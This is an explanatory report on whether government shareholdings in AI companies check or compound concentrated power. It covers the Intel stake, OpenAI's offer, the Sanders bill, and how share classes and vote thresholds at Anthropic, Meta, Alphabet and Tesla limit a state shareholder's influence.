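# Does State Ownership of AI Firms Check or Compound the Concentration of Power?

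## What does a government get when it owns part of an AI firm?

A public stake is a block of shares in a private company, held by a government or by another body on the public's behalf. Governments have owned parts of railways, oil companies and banks for generations. In the United States, the practice has lately spread to technology. Klaassen (2026), in *The Invisible Hand Wasn't Meant to Be Held by the State*, counts 40 companies in which the federal government has bought stakes in little over a year, starting with the chipmaker Intel in August 2025. The firms that build the most capable AI systems may be next. OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, has proposed giving the government a 5% stake, and Senator Bernie Sanders wants the public to receive half of every large AI company.

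The state shareholder is the ministry, fund, commission or trust that holds a government's stake in an AI firm and decides how to use it. Its power over the firm varies greatly. Two governments could each own a tenth of an AI firm, and one could have a real say in its decisions while the other held little more than a financial asset.

### The rights inside a share

A share is a bundle of rights that a company can separate. It usually includes what economists call cash-flow rights: dividends if the board declares any, a portion of whatever remains if the company closes, and the proceeds when the holder sells. A government can hold these rights for a long time without receiving any money. Intel's share price has climbed steeply since Washington bought in, but Sebastian Mallaby points out in a Council on Foreign Relations podcast that taxpayers collect nothing from a paper gain if the government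 never sells (Patterson and Mallaby, *Why Washington Is Considering a Stake in OpenAI*).

Shareholders vote on a few large questions, such as mergers, changes to the company's charter (its basic rules) and who sits on the board of directors. They do not vote on products or budgets. The vote on directors matters most because directors decide so much else. Some companies separate the right to elect directors from other voting rights and give it to a particular shareholder.

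Owning shares would by itself give a government little information about an AI model still in development. Anyone can read a listed company's published accounts, and the law of Delaware, where most large American companies are incorporated, lets shareholders inspect only certain records, and only for a proper purpose. Directors can see far more. An investor who wants safety-test results before a launch would normally have to negotiate a contractual right to them or a seat on the board.

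The Intel deal shows how far the rights of ownership can be separated. Washington got most of the financial rights, with some limits on when and how it can sell, and votes that it mostly cannot use against the board. The government agreed to buy 433.3 million shares, or 9.9% of the company. Intel described the holding as passive, with no board seat and no governance or information rights. The shares carry votes, but under the terms in Intel's *Form 8-K* (2025), a notice to investors, the Commerce Department must generally cast them as Intel's board recommends. It may vote freely on a few matters, including any move that would seriously harm Intel's relationship with the government.

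### From the shareholders' meeting to the model

In American companies, shareholders usually elect the board, the board appoints and can dismiss the chief executive, and the chief executive runs the company. A shareholder who dislikes a decision has to persuade or replace the directors, who must then persuade or replace the chief executive; the shareholder cannot give orders to the engineers directly. Directors also owe legal duties to the company and its shareholders as a whole, so even a director chosen by the government could not simply follow its orders.

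At an AI firm, the decisions at the end of this chain include what to train, how much computing power to buy, what data to use and which abilities to aim for. The spending involved is large enough to interest any board. *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (Mowshowitz, 2026) puts the computing commitments of Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, at roughly $800 billion.

An AI firm also decides who gets access to its models. Anthropic withheld its Mythos model from general release because it was so good at finding security flaws, and instead gave it to selected technology companies and organisations responsible for critical software. That decision is partly the board's. According to Anthropic's *The Long-Term Benefit Trust*, directors may weigh effects on the public against shareholders' financial interests when deciding whether to deploy an AI system.

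The least visible decisions concern what the model is instructed to do. Developers train a model to follow certain rules and give it further instructions when it runs, and both shape which requests it helps with and which it refuses. A policy change by the firm's leaders can therefore alter the behaviour of every copy in use. *Anthropic's IPO reveals who will really control Claude* (Popular AI, 2026) tells ordinary users that the people with the votes may shape Claude's acceptable uses for years.

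Formal authority over a company does not always bring control of it. In November 2023 OpenAI's board dismissed the chief executive, Sam Altman. Five days later Altman was back and most of the directors behind the dismissal had gone. *AI Governance*, an essay by the investment firm Variant, notes that this required no change to the company's formal structure. Almost all the staff had threatened to leave, and a board can do little with an AI company that has no researchers. A state shareholder with a majority of the votes could face the same problem.

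### Who holds the votes

An ordinary share carries one vote and a proportionate claim to money. A non-voting share carries the same claim but no vote, and a high-vote share carries several votes, often ten. Anthropic, which sold shares to the public in November 2026, has a more elaborate set of share classes. The classes below come from its *Form S-1* (2026), the prospectus it filed before the sale.

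| Class | Main holders | Claim to money | Votes |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A | Public investors | Yes | One per share |
| N | Strategic business partners | Yes | None, except where the law requires |
| F (a single share) | A company belonging to the seven co-founders | None | 50.1% of the total on general matters |
| T | The Long-Term Benefit Trust | None | Elects and removes a majority of the directors |
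| E | Employees other than the co-founders | None | Certain limited matters only |

Vonk (2026), in *Anthropic goes public*, found that the company's documents still showed five classes of shares after the listing. The public offering came to 1.127 billion Class A shares at $83 each, or about $93.5 billion, according to Anthropic's (2026) closing announcement. On general matters, the founders' one share, which has no claim to profits, outvotes all the buyers combined.

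This is founder control, in which founders hold majority voting power through special shares, whatever part of the company's value they own. SpaceX, the rocket company that also owns the AI developer xAI, is a more conventional example. Its insiders hold shares with ten votes each. *The Governance of Dual-Class Firms* (Adams and Ferreira, 2026) reports that Elon Musk has about 42% of the cash-flow rights and more than 80% of the votes. Anthropic's founders have less formal control, since the trust, whose members have no financial interest in the company, elects most of the board. Mowshowitz nevertheless reads the filing to mean that the founders will largely run the company, and that together with the employees they can overrule the trust.

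For a government, then, the percentage in the headline settles very little. Ordinary shares in a founder-controlled company bring money and a minority vote. That may be enough, depending on the aim. Altman presents OpenAI's offer as a way for Americans to share in the gains from AI, and non-voting shares would do that perfectly well. Sanders's plan includes voting shares and government seats on boards, which only make sense if the government means to influence what the companies do. (How many votes it would need is a separate calculation.)

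A government can also have power over a company while owning almost none of it. A golden share, often a single share, gives its holder a veto or other special power over named decisions. When Japan's Nippon Steel bought U.S. Steel in 2025, the U.S. government obtained a golden share that lets it block certain decisions, including moving the company's headquarters out of Pittsburgh. Such a veto does not let the holder choose the chief executive or tell the company what to make.

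Full nationalisation is at the other end. The state takes over the whole company and gains every right described so far, as Britain did with the failing bank Northern Rock in 2008. The American rescues of the same period did not go that far. The US government ended up with about 92% of the insurer AIG and 60% of General Motors, as Rebecca Patterson recalls in the same podcast, and had sold both stakes by about 2013.

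### Owner, regulator, customer, commander

A government that owns no shares in an AI company still has a great deal of power over it. As a regulator, it makes rules and punishes those who break them. In 2023, for example, President Biden ordered developers of powerful models to give the government their safety-test results. In June 2026, President Trump's administration issued a softer order, which rejected licensing and set up a voluntary process for officials to examine a model during the 30 days before its release.

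As a customer, the state can attach conditions to its money or buy from another supplier. Anthropic supplied Claude to the American military on the condition that nobody use it for mass surveillance of Americans or for fully autonomous weapons. The Pentagon objected to a supplier setting limits on lawful uses. The Cairo Review's *Will Washington and Beijing Nationalize AI Labs?* treats the dispute that followed in early 2026 as one over who defines those limits. The Pentagon had no shareholder vote in Anthropic, and its most obvious source of leverage was the contract.

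In wartime or an emergency, the state can act as a commander and, without a contract, require a company to produce what it wants or take over its facilities, as the United States did with whole industries during the Second World War. Such commands can be hard to distinguish from regulation. In 2026 the government directed a temporary restriction on access to Anthropic's Fable 5 model after officials came to believe that users could bypass its safeguards. According to the Cairo Review, cloud providers, AI companies, intelligence agencies and the White House seem to have improvised the decision together, and it remained unclear who had the authority to make it.

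Ownership gives a government influence from inside the company. An owner can privately raise any matter with one company and help choose the people who will make its future decisions. A regulator, by contrast, normally has to cite a law and apply it to every firm in the same position, and a company can challenge the result in court. It is unclear how much ownership adds to the state's other powers, which are already extensive, and the Cairo Review argues that authority over the release of models now matters more.

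The roles also interfere with one another. The OECD, an organisation of mostly wealthy democracies, advises governments in its principles of corporate governance to avoid or carefully manage conflicting objectives within one institution, such as attracting business and punishing violations. A government that owns part of a company it regulates has a similar conflict. Intel warned its investors in 2025 that the government, its new shareholder, might have different interests from theirs and also had substantial powers over the laws and regulations that affect the company.

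### Two kinds of concentrated power

Power becomes more concentrated when fewer people can make decisions that affect everyone else and fewer people can stop them. With AI, the worry goes beyond ordinary corporate influence because some people expect decisive AI, meaning systems so capable that whoever controlled them alone could gain a lasting hold over a state or its rivals.

A firm's leaders might hold the controlling votes. Open MIC's *Investor Brief* (2026), written to persuade shareholders, warns that special share classes will leave transformative technologies under the control of a few insiders without any oversight. Adams and Ferreira do find that the proportion of American companies going public with unequal voting rights rose from about 10% in 2000 to about 35% in 2025, with the recent growth concentrated in founder-led technology firms. They find no evidence that chief executives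 at these companies stay in office longer than others, which casts doubt on the assumption that extra votes make a founder impossible to remove. But tenure is a poor measure of what a founder can do while in charge.

The other danger comes from the president, prime minister or ministers in office, who gain if the state shareholder obeys them. They already direct the army, the police and the tax authorities. Elections, courts and legislatures restrain them, and so does their need for many people to carry out their orders, since some may refuse. AI that could do those people's work would weaken this last restraint.

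A private company can also refuse, as Anthropic did over domestic surveillance, so reducing one of the two dangers can increase the other. If the state acquires enough votes to replace the board, the founders can no longer do as they please, as intended. But sitting leaders could use the same votes to install directors who drop the company's objections to surveillance. If the company is instead shielded from the government, its founders again answer to almost nobody.

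State ownership can reduce the founders' power without increasing the government's by the same amount. A veto over the sale of a company, for example, would restrain the founders without giving ministers any power to instruct the model. State ownership could also increase the power of both, if founders and sitting leaders agree to protect each other's positions.

In *Sharing the Algorithm*, the law professors Bearer-Friend and Polcz propose a one-time tax that AI companies would pay in shares. Avi-Yonah (2026), in *Should the Government Control the Major AI Firms*, quotes their promise that the public would gain a greater voice in the companies' decisions. Klaassen sees the stakes Washington has already taken as bids for control with no exit strategy. Supporters of a public stake believe it would give citizens, through institutions answerable to them, a say in companies whose leaders could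 otherwise decide alone how to use an extraordinarily powerful technology. Critics believe it would hand that technology to whoever is in office, who already command the other powers of the state and may use AI to hold on to them.

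## Which public stakes in AI firms have been taken or proposed?

The American government has bought shares in chipmakers and other suppliers to the AI industry. Public reporting up to early December 2026 shows no purchase of shares in OpenAI, Anthropic or any other American developer of leading models. The moves toward public stakes in those companies so far are an offer from OpenAI, several encouraging remarks from President Trump, and a Senate bill that would take half of each company.

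### From Intel's grants to OpenAI's offer

In August 2025 the Trump administration bought about 10% of Intel's shares with $8.9 billion that the government had already promised to give the company. Of this, $5.7 billion was unpaid grants under the CHIPS Act, a 2022 law that subsidises American chip factories, and $3.2 billion came from a programme to make secure chips for the military.

More purchases followed, though counts of them differ. *MAGA hates AI, but Trump agrees with Bernie* (Lichtenberg, 2026) cites an estimate of roughly 20 companies by early June from the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank. Three weeks later People's Policy Project (2026), a left-wing think tank, put the number at 29 and the value at about $27 billion. Klaassen's later figure is 40. The totals don't cover quite the same things, since Cato includes golden shares and warrants (rights to buy shares later)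 and People's Policy Project includes loans. In May 2026 the administration also announced a plan to put $2 billion into nine companies working on quantum computers, experimental machines that use quantum physics to do certain calculations faster.

OpenAI had by then proposed a "Public Wealth Fund" in its April 2026 paper, *Industrial Policy for the Intelligence Age*. The fund would give every citizen, including people who own no shares, a stake in the growth AI produces. Trump had called for a national fund of this sort in February 2025, without mentioning AI. No formal fund exists, and Tad DeHaven of Cato, quoted in Leddy's *Sanders calls for tax on 'systemically important AI activity,' payable in equity*, points out that a president cannot create one by executive order.

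According to Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Proposes Handing Over Up To 5% Stake To US Government*, the company had also discussed a more specific offer with White House officials for over a year, a donation of between 1% and 5% of its shares. Polcz and Bearer-Friend (2026), the law professors whose work inspired the Senate bill, describe Trump and Altman in *An AI Tax Could Be the Great Equalizer America Needs* as scrambling to compete with Sanders. But if the reports are right, Altman was making his pitch well before Sanders announced anything.

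Sanders set out his plan at the start of June. On June 5 Trump told reporters that the government might take stakes in OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI: "You make them a partnership in this revolution." Stan (2026), in *Trump eyes public stake in $850bn OpenAI as Sanders wants 50%*, noted the next day that no legal mechanism existed for giving the public such shares. In July the Financial Times reported that Altman was suggesting that each leading AI company hand over 5%, according to Moon's (2026) summary in *OpenAI reportedly wants all AI companies to give the US government* a stake. At the $850 billion valuation in Stan's headline, OpenAI's 5% would be worth about $42 billion. If its rivals gave the same percentage, their shareholders would also lose part of their holdings.

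Anthropic has made no such offer. It has proposed national sovereign wealth funds (government-owned investment funds) with stakes in AI, and Sanders cites this as industry support for his bill. This overstates the support, because a fund can buy shares on the stock market, and a company that favours one has not agreed to give up its own equity. In a June essay, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, discussed funding a basic income through taxes on the relevant companies or on capital gains. Anthropic and the administration both deny having discussed a government stake in the company (Stan, 2026, *Trump says the US might take a stake in OpenAI and Anthropic*).

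Trump's latest public statement on the subject, also covered in the same article, was an interview with TIME published on October 1, nearly four months after the June remarks. He ruled out nationalising the leading AI companies. Asked why the government did not take shares in them as it had in Intel, he answered, "I might. Maybe I could do that," and put the gain on Intel at about $60 billion.

Roll Call's *Sovereign wealth fund tax on AI companies unveiled by Sanders* described Sanders's bill, S. 4825, as unlikely to become law while Republicans ran Congress, and BillTrack50's *American A.I. Sovereign Wealth Fund Act* (2026) still listed it in committee in August. The Democrats won both houses in November and take control in January 2027, but the bill lapses with the old Congress, so Sanders would have to introduce it again. Trump could also veto it, and overriding a veto takes a two-thirds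 vote in both houses. A negotiated stake faces fewer obstacles, as the administration needed no new law to take its stake in Intel. But if DeHaven is right that a proper fund requires legislation, the Democrats will also have a say over OpenAI's version of the idea.

### What the Sanders bill would do

The *American A.I. Sovereign Wealth Fund Act*, which Sanders introduced in the U.S. Senate on June 18, 2026, would impose a tax that companies pay in their own shares. Each company would issue enough new shares to leave the Treasury holding 50% of the total, whatever its charter says about the number of shares or who must approve them.

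To give the government a fraction *r* of the enlarged total, a company with *N* shares has to issue *N* × *r* / (1 − *r*) new ones. A 5% stake requires about 5.3 new shares for every 100 old ones. A 50% stake requires 100, which doubles the number of shares. Existing owners keep all their shares, but with a 50% public stake, someone who held 10% of the company now holds 5%. A company that underpays would owe enough new shares to bring the public stake to 60%, or 150 for every 100 old ones.

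The Treasury would receive shares of every class in proportion. This would reduce founders' control, because the government would get half of any high-vote shares as well as half of the ordinary ones. At Anthropic, the wording seems to require a second Class F share to match the single one the founders hold, but the bill does not explain how the two shares would divide 50.1% of the votes.

The tax, which Sanders calls one-time, would continue to apply after the first payment. Whenever a company later issued shares, including shares for its employees, it would have to issue the same number to the government so that the public stake did not shrink. A company also could not reduce its bill by buying back shares beforehand.

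The tax would reach well beyond the famous developers. It would apply to any company with more than $200 million a year in receipts from AI data centres, computing equipment for AI, advanced robotics or "AI services", so a robot maker could owe half its shares even if it had never trained a large model. "AI services" means developing, distributing or selling models whose training took at least 10²⁵ arithmetic operations.

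This breadth probably explains why estimates of the fund's size differ so much. People's Policy Project estimates more than $1 trillion, counting only OpenAI, Anthropic and a separate company for Google's Gemini models. *Don't fall for Bernie Sanders's authoritarian AI power grab*, a Washington Examiner opinion piece hostile to the plan, values a half stake in the top seven AI companies at around $2.5 trillion. The Office of Sen. Bernie Sanders puts the fund at $7 trillion in *Sanders Introduces Legislation to Create $7 Trillion AI Sovereign Wealth Fund*, which implies companies worth $14 trillion altogether. That total is hard to reach without counting the chipmakers and data-centre owners.

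The promised payments depend on the largest estimate of the fund's value, $7 trillion. Congress could spend 5% of that each year, or $350 billion, on direct payments and on needs such as health care and housing. This amounts to about $1,000 for every American. Sanders told reporters that the fund could not sell its shares and that the money would come from company dividends, but he acknowledged that many AI firms make no profit. OpenAI projected a loss of $14 billion for 2026, according to internal documents cited by Lichtenberg. The public might therefore receive very little cash from its large shareholding for some years.

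The Federal Trade Commission, the agency that enforces competition law, would require companies that combine AI with other work to separate their AI businesses within 90 days, which is very little time for companies of this size. Google, for example, would have to part with Gemini. The separated AI businesses could not have shared directors, joint ventures with outsiders or a parent company in another line of business. The rule would also forbid any entity with a non-AI business from holding an AI company. Read literally, that would exclude the business partners who own Anthropic's Class N shares.

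### The seven commissioners

The bill would create an Independent Commission for Democratic AI inside the Treasury to act as the state shareholder. The president would appoint its seven members, with the Senate's consent, from congressional leaders' lists. The Senate majority leader would supply the lists for the chair and for the members who represent labour, AI expertise and public safety or national security. The Speaker of the House would supply those for the vice-chair and for the experts in fund management and privacy. No more than four members could belong to one party. Members would serve five-year terms, and the president could dismiss them only for inefficiency, neglect of duty or malfeasance.

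Sanders's office describes the lists as bipartisan, but the bill doesn't require them to be. The majority leader or Speaker must consult the senior member of each party on the relevant committee for five of the seats, but need not accept anyone's suggestions. They don't have to consult anyone about the chair and vice-chair. The bill also sets no minimum length for a list, so a leader could apparently submit a single name. The midterms would have an immediate effect here, because if the Act became law in 2027, Democrats would write all seven lists and a Republican president would choose from them.

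The conflict-of-interest rules are strict. Commissioners could hold no shares in AI companies, could not have worked for one in the previous two years, and could not take a job with one for five years afterwards. Every quarter the commission would have to publish how it had voted. (The drafting is rough in places. One clause bars anyone who sits on an AI company's board from being a commissioner, while another demands an annual report on what commissioners do on those boards.)

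The commission must manage the shares to promote worker welfare, public safety, fair competition among AI companies, environmental sustainability and financial solvency. It must consult the Secretary of Labor, a member of the president's cabinet. The bill does not rank the five goals. A data centre that makes a company solvent may harm the environment, and a delay for safety reasons may cost jobs, so decisions would depend largely on the commissioners' own priorities.

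They would pursue those priorities through company directors. The commission must use its votes to place as many representatives on each board as its shares allow, and these directors must advance the five goals. An ordinary director who knowingly sacrificed the company's interests to a government policy would risk a lawsuit from other shareholders. The Act removes that risk by declaring the goals a proper purpose, even where they conflict with the financial interests of the company or its other owners, and by protecting both the directors and the board's resulting decisions from legal challenge. For a supporter, this protection makes the votes useful. It also removes one of the few ways a private shareholder could contest a decision that served sitting leaders, provided the directors could connect the decision to something as broad as public safety.

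Another clause could frustrate Sanders's aim of letting the public slow AI down. The commission may not vote its shares in competing companies in a way that has the effect of coordinating their competitive conduct. This stops the government from running the industry as a cartel. But slowing only one company would let its rivals get ahead, and if the commission tried to slow all of them together, the companies could argue that it had broken this rule.

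### The article behind the bill

The idea came from Bearer-Friend and Polcz's *Sharing the Algorithm*. Coy reports in *The Big Disagreement* that Sanders proposed the stakes after seeing it, and that Bearer-Friend and Polcz had been presenting the concept at conferences for a couple of years. *Sharing the Algorithm* is more cautious than the bill. Bearer-Friend and Polcz write that they do not envisage a controlling interest, and they propose a one-time tax because even a low annual tax would eventually produce one.

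They suggest three forms in which a company might pay. It could issue more of each class of share it already has, which is simple but gives the public more power in some companies than in others. It could put its AI business into a separate entity and hand over part of that, but it might then manipulate the entity's value with no independent investors to object. Or the law could specify a new kind of share with fixed rights, such as board seats. Sanders chose the first form and ordered mixed businesses to break up.

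| | Bearer-Friend and Polcz | The Senate bill |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Size of stake | Below control; rate left to politics | 50% |
| Form of payment | Three options | New shares of every class |
| Later share issues | No further tax proposed | The same 50% applies |
| Mixed businesses | Could pay with part of an AI subsidiary | Must separate within 90 days |
| Who holds the shares | The public directly, or a public fund | A fund under the seven-member commission |

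The article judges the rate by whether it would give the public enough say to address AI's harms and enough profit to compensate workers and creators, while damaging private investment as little as possible. Bearer-Friend and Polcz accept that the tax would slow AI development somewhat, because it would make investment less attractive and let the public delay harmful projects. They offer no calculation that leads to 50%, but they have embraced the bill. In *What A Tax On AI Can Teach The Left*, they argue that so large a stake would let the fund sell some shares without losing influence. That is hard to reconcile with Sanders's account of a fund that cannot sell.

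They now mainly criticize the voluntary alternative, a deal between Trump and Altman. They predict it would give the government non-voting shares or a contractual cut of revenue, which a later administration could cancel, and they call it a form of bribery to hold off regulation. No agreement exists, so the predicted terms cannot be checked. The Intel deal lends them some support, because there too the government accepted a large holding with little say, but the charge of bribery is speculation about motive.

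### Who supports what

People on the same side of politics disagree about public stakes in AI firms. Sanders wants the votes as much as the money, so that the public has "the ability to stand up and say no", as quoted in Roll Call. Trump likes the money and the partnership but opposes regulation and has not backed the tax. Vice President Vance said that Trump prefers "pre-distribution" to giving away cash, according to Tom's Hardware's *Bernie Sanders files bill proposing 50% public ownership of US AI firms*. Altman told Sanders that he agreed with some public ownership in principle, but not with a half share.

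David Sacks, previously Trump's adviser on AI and cryptocurrency, attacked the Sanders plan on the morning of June 5, warning that nationalising AI would speed up a fusion of corporations and government that had already begun. But Trump endorsed public stakes hours later. Cato opposes both Trump and Sanders on this. DeHaven wants the administration to unwind its existing holdings, arguing that a government that buys from AI companies, taxes them and investigates them cannot stay neutral once it owns them. The R Street Institute, another free-market think tank, attacked the plan in *Sanders' Soviet approach to AI a failure in-the-making* (2026), and the conservative-leaning American Action Forum expects the bill to slow innovation.

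The left is divided too. Wilkins and Tucker (2026) defend government stakes in *How Public Equity Can Promote a Revived American Democracy* and believe critics overlook the civic benefits. The economist Dean Baker asks why any progressive would want to give Trump more power over business. People's Policy Project supports the bill but thinks "sovereign wealth fund" is the wrong name for what it creates. It points out that Norway distinguishes between diversified savings held for returns and large strategic holdings, such as its 67% of the energy company Equinor. A half stake in OpenAI would be a strategic holding. Sanders's example of Alaska's oil fund, which paid each resident $1,000 in 2025, is therefore good evidence that a government can share out investment income, but not that it can steer a company.

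### A tax or a taking

The Fifth Amendment to the US Constitution forbids the government to take private property without just compensation, and the Sanders bill offers none. In *Bernie Sanders' Dangerous and Unconstitutional Plan to Expropriate AI Firms*, Ilya Somin, a law professor who writes for the blog The Volokh Conspiracy, argues that the bill is therefore unconstitutional, because shares are property and seizing half of them is still a taking. The Supreme Court has found a taking even where a law required a landlord to give up only a small part of a roof for a cable box.

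Somin argues that calling the seizure a tax makes no difference. If it did, the government could take a house by charging its owner a tax payable in rights over the land. Somin adds that control is central to ownership, and that Sanders openly wants control. Somin considers stakes like those Trump has acquired through subsidies and pressure less obviously unconstitutional, but still bad policy.

Bearer-Friend and Polcz reply that governments have long collected taxes in things other than money. In 1929 the Supreme Court let Maryland collect a tax in oyster shells, which the state used to restore the oyster beds of Chesapeake Bay. The Court treated the shells as ordinary articles of commerce, and Bearer-Friend and Polcz think shares are too. They also argue that issuing new shares only dilutes the value of existing ones and doesn't confiscate them. This second argument is weak on its own,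 because an owner whose claim on the company falls by half loses as much as one who hands over half of their shares.

They are more open about the difficulty in their own article, which identifies the most substantial hurdle as fungibility, meaning whether one unit of the property is as good as any other. On one reading of the case law, a general demand for money or something interchangeable is a tax, while a demand for a specific asset is a taking. No court has decided which of these a demand for publicly traded shares would be. The article also cites tests based on whether the charge falls on a broad group, which favours Sanders, and whether it attaches to particular property, which does not. Opponents could also call the charge a "direct tax", which the constitution requires Congress to divide among the states by population.

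The bill makes the fungibility argument harder than it needs to be. Anyone can buy Anthropic's Class A shares on the stock market, so those are fungible, like oyster shells. Nobody can buy the founders' Class F share, and the government wants its equivalent because of the votes attached. A smaller tax in ordinary shares would be easier to defend, but it would leave founder control largely intact. If the courts sided with Somin, the government would owe the owners fair market value. By Sanders's own estimate, that is $7 trillion, roughly what the federal government spends in a year.

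## How could a public stake restrain an AI firm, and how large must it be?

Bearer-Friend and Polcz prefer a tax paid in shares to one paid in cash mainly because shares also give the public votes, while a cash tax leaves the company's decisions with the same people. Shareholders can vote at the first annual meeting, whereas an income tax paid in cash may raise nothing for years if a young technology company is making losses.

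Bearer-Friend and Polcz expect owners to act sooner than regulators, because an owner gets information directly from the company and can object before any harm occurs, while a regulator mostly reacts. American regulators also have few AI laws to enforce. Bearer-Friend and Polcz quote Sanders's complaint that Congress has not passed one significant law on AI's effects. Public representatives on the board might, for example, make a company look harder for racial bias in its models. Sanders has a more forceful role in mind. Fortune (2026) described "equal board seats" that would help the government block decisions it considered harmful.

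Public votes would also dilute the influence of the largest shareholders. In Stanford Law School's podcast interview *The Case for a Public Share in AI* (2026), Polcz credits Sanders with the point that critics should compare a public stake with the present arrangement, in which AI companies' executives make these decisions. This fairly answers critics whose only objection is that a public fund would be imperfect, but it assumes a stake large enough to change what the executives do.

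Restraining a firm through shareholder votes also depends on somebody casting them. Bearer-Friend and Polcz consider giving shares directly to citizens, but most small shareholders are passive, and those who did vote would have little influence. A single fund could vote all the shares together. As an example of what shareholders can achieve, they cite votes that require a company to carry out a racial equity audit. An audit may embarrass a company into changing course, but it is a much weaker restraint than stopping the release of a dangerous model.

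### What 5, 34 and 50 votes can do

Suppose an AI company has 100 votes. The founders hold 30, and outside investors held the other 70 until the state bought some of those votes. If everyone takes part, an ordinary proposal needs more than half the votes, or at least 51. Some companies also require a supermajority for certain changes. If the requirement is two-thirds, a proposal needs 67.

| State | Founders | Other investors | Can the state alone block an ordinary proposal? | Can it alone block a two-thirds proposal? | Extra votes it needs to pass an ordinary proposal |
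| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 5 | 30 | 65 | No | No | 46 |
| 34 | 30 | 36 | No | Yes | 17 |
| 50 | 30 | 20 | Yes | Yes | 1 |

With 5 votes, the state barely changes the founders' position. The founders need 21 votes from other shareholders to pass a proposal, and they can now seek them among 65 outside votes instead of 70. To defeat the proposal, the state would have to persuade the holders of 45 of those 65 votes.

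With 34 of every 100 votes, the state can block anything that needs two-thirds, because the other shareholders have only 66. But this power exists only where a company has adopted such a rule, since Delaware law normally requires just a majority of the shares for a merger or a change to the charter. Tesla does have supermajority rules. Electrek (2025) notes that proposals to remove them have won a majority but never the required supermajority, so a minority has kept them in place.

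With 50 of the 100 votes, the state can block any proposal, because the other shareholders' 50 votes are not a majority. The state also cannot pass a proposal if all the other shareholders oppose it, because a tied vote fails.

That last limit is weaker than it looks, because the state is only one vote short of a majority and some shareholders don't vote. If the holders of ten votes out of 100 stay away, the state has 50 of the 90 votes cast and wins any question decided by a majority of votes cast. It would still fall short where the law requires a majority of all outstanding shares, as Delaware's does for mergers. The 60% stake that Sanders's bill would impose on companies that underpay the tax would be enough for those votes too.

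For stakes below half, the result depends on how divided the other shareholders are. Suppose the state holds a fraction *s* of the votes and opposes a proposal that a fraction *p* of the other votes supports. The proposal wins *p*(1 − *s*) of the total, and the state defeats it if that comes to one half or less. It therefore needs

*s* ≥ 1 − 1/(2*p*).

A 5% stake can defeat an ordinary proposal only if no more than about 52.6% of the other votes support it, while a 34% stake can defeat one that has three-quarters of the other votes.

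Bearer-Friend and Polcz's article proposed a stake too small for control. Under majority rule, however, a stake well short of control can't guarantee a veto either, because a guaranteed veto takes 50 of 100 votes and control takes 51. In the Stanford Law School interview, Bearer-Friend describes the tax rate as "just a dial" and accepts that Sanders's 50% makes the governance of the fund matter more, but changing the rate doesn't solve this problem.

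Under a supermajority rule, a public shareholder with a third of the votes could block a decision but not make one alone. A golden share can give it the same power to block with almost no votes. A law could also assign board seats directly. Bearer-Friend and Polcz note that German law reserves a proportion of board seats for representatives of labour, and suggest that a similar quota could apply to AI companies.

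They warn that a voluntary deal would probably bring only non-voting shares, but with the 5% stake OpenAI has offered, losing the votes would matter less than they imply, because 5% of the votes would decide only very close contests. A government that accepted such a deal would lose more by not asking for a board seat, access to safety-test results or a veto over particular decisions.

### When the founders have most of the votes

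Many AI companies are harder to influence than the imaginary company. At Meta, which developed the Llama models, Mark Zuckerberg held about 13.5% of the shares but 60.8% of the votes on April 1, 2026, according to the company's proxy statement (Meta, 2026). Meta had 2.196 billion Class A shares with one vote each and 342 million Class B shares with ten votes each, and he owned nearly all the Class B shares.

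To give the government a 5% stake in new Class A shares, Meta would have to issue about 134 million of them. They would carry only 2.3% of the votes, because each of Zuckerberg's shares has ten votes. The last row of the table shows the result if the government instead received half of every share class, as under the Senate bill.

| Share of Meta's votes | State | Zuckerberg | Everyone else |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
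| April 2026 | 0% | 60.8% | 39.2% |
| With 5% of the company in Class A shares | 2.3% | 59.4% | 38.3% |
| With half of every class | 50% | 30.4% | 19.6% |

The 5% stake could not change the result of any ordinary vote on which Zuckerberg had made up his mind. Even with every other shareholder on its side, the government would lose by about 59 to 41. Half of every class would turn Meta into something very close to the last row of the earlier table, with the founder on 30 and the state one vote short of command. (The bill would first make Meta separate its AI business, so the figures apply only if the new company copied Meta's share classes.)

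Ordinary shares could also end Zuckerberg's majority, but Meta would have to issue about 1.2 billion new Class A shares to bring him down to exactly half the votes. The government would then own 32% of the company and have 18% of the votes, and Zuckerberg could still block anything he disliked.

Control of Google's parent company is more finely balanced. Alphabet's *Notice of 2026 Annual Meeting of Shareholders and Proxy Statement* (2026) lists Larry Page with 27.4% of the votes and Sergey Brin with 25.3%. The two founders have a majority only together, so a modest public stake could matter if they ever disagreed. New Class A shares carrying about 5.2% of the votes would bring their combined holding down to half. Taking Alphabet's Class C shares, which carry no votes, would not reduce the founders' power. At Anthropic, no number of ordinary shares would end the founders' majority on general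 matters, because their single share carries a fixed majority of those votes.

Votes at Meta show how little other shareholders can do against a founder's majority. ICCR (2026), a coalition of faith-based and other investors, calculates that a human rights proposal in 2025 won more than 46% of the votes excluding Zuckerberg's. If this figure, which comes from the proposal's backers, is right, a 5% public stake voting the same way would have raised support to about half of the independent votes, and the proposal would still have failed. The newsletter corpgov, in *Meta AGM Results*, puts support for a 2026 proposal on data protection and AI chatbots at 21.3%.

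A government might still find such votes useful, since a founder who keeps overruling most of the other owners may come under pressure from the press or staff. But that pressure comes from publicity, which a government can get in plenty of ways without buying shares.

### Norway votes against Elon Musk

A state shareholder should find it easier to win at Tesla, because Elon Musk does not hold a majority of the votes. In November 2025 the company asked shareholders to approve a share award to Musk that could be worth $1 trillion. Norway's government owns part of Tesla through its wealth fund. DealStreetAsia's *Norway wealth fund to vote against Musk's $1 trillion pay package* put the holding at 1.12%, worth $17 billion.

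Norges Bank Investment Management, which runs the fund, voted against the award. It acknowledged the value Musk had created but objected to the award's size and the dilution of other shareholders. It also thought the plan did too little about "key person risk", the danger of depending heavily on one individual. It opposed two of the three directors standing for election, citing shareholders' right to change a board that does not act in their interest. Bloomberg Law's *Tesla’s $1 Trillion Musk Award Opposed by Norway Wealth Fund* (2025) called the vote the biggest show of opposition yet by a major shareholder.

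Musk won the vote. Texas law allowed him to vote his own shares, which Reuters' *Norwegian opposition complicates Musk's path to $1 trillion pay deal* (2025) put at 15.3% of the voting power, but *Tesla's Shareholders Want Elon to Get Paid* (2025), a newsletter analysis, found that the pay proposals would have passed even without insiders' votes. A separate advisory resolution on executive pay, which the Norwegian fund supported, won 78.2% of the vote, or 69.2% without insiders. By the formula above, a new shareholder would need about 36% of the votes to defeat a proposal with 78.2% support.

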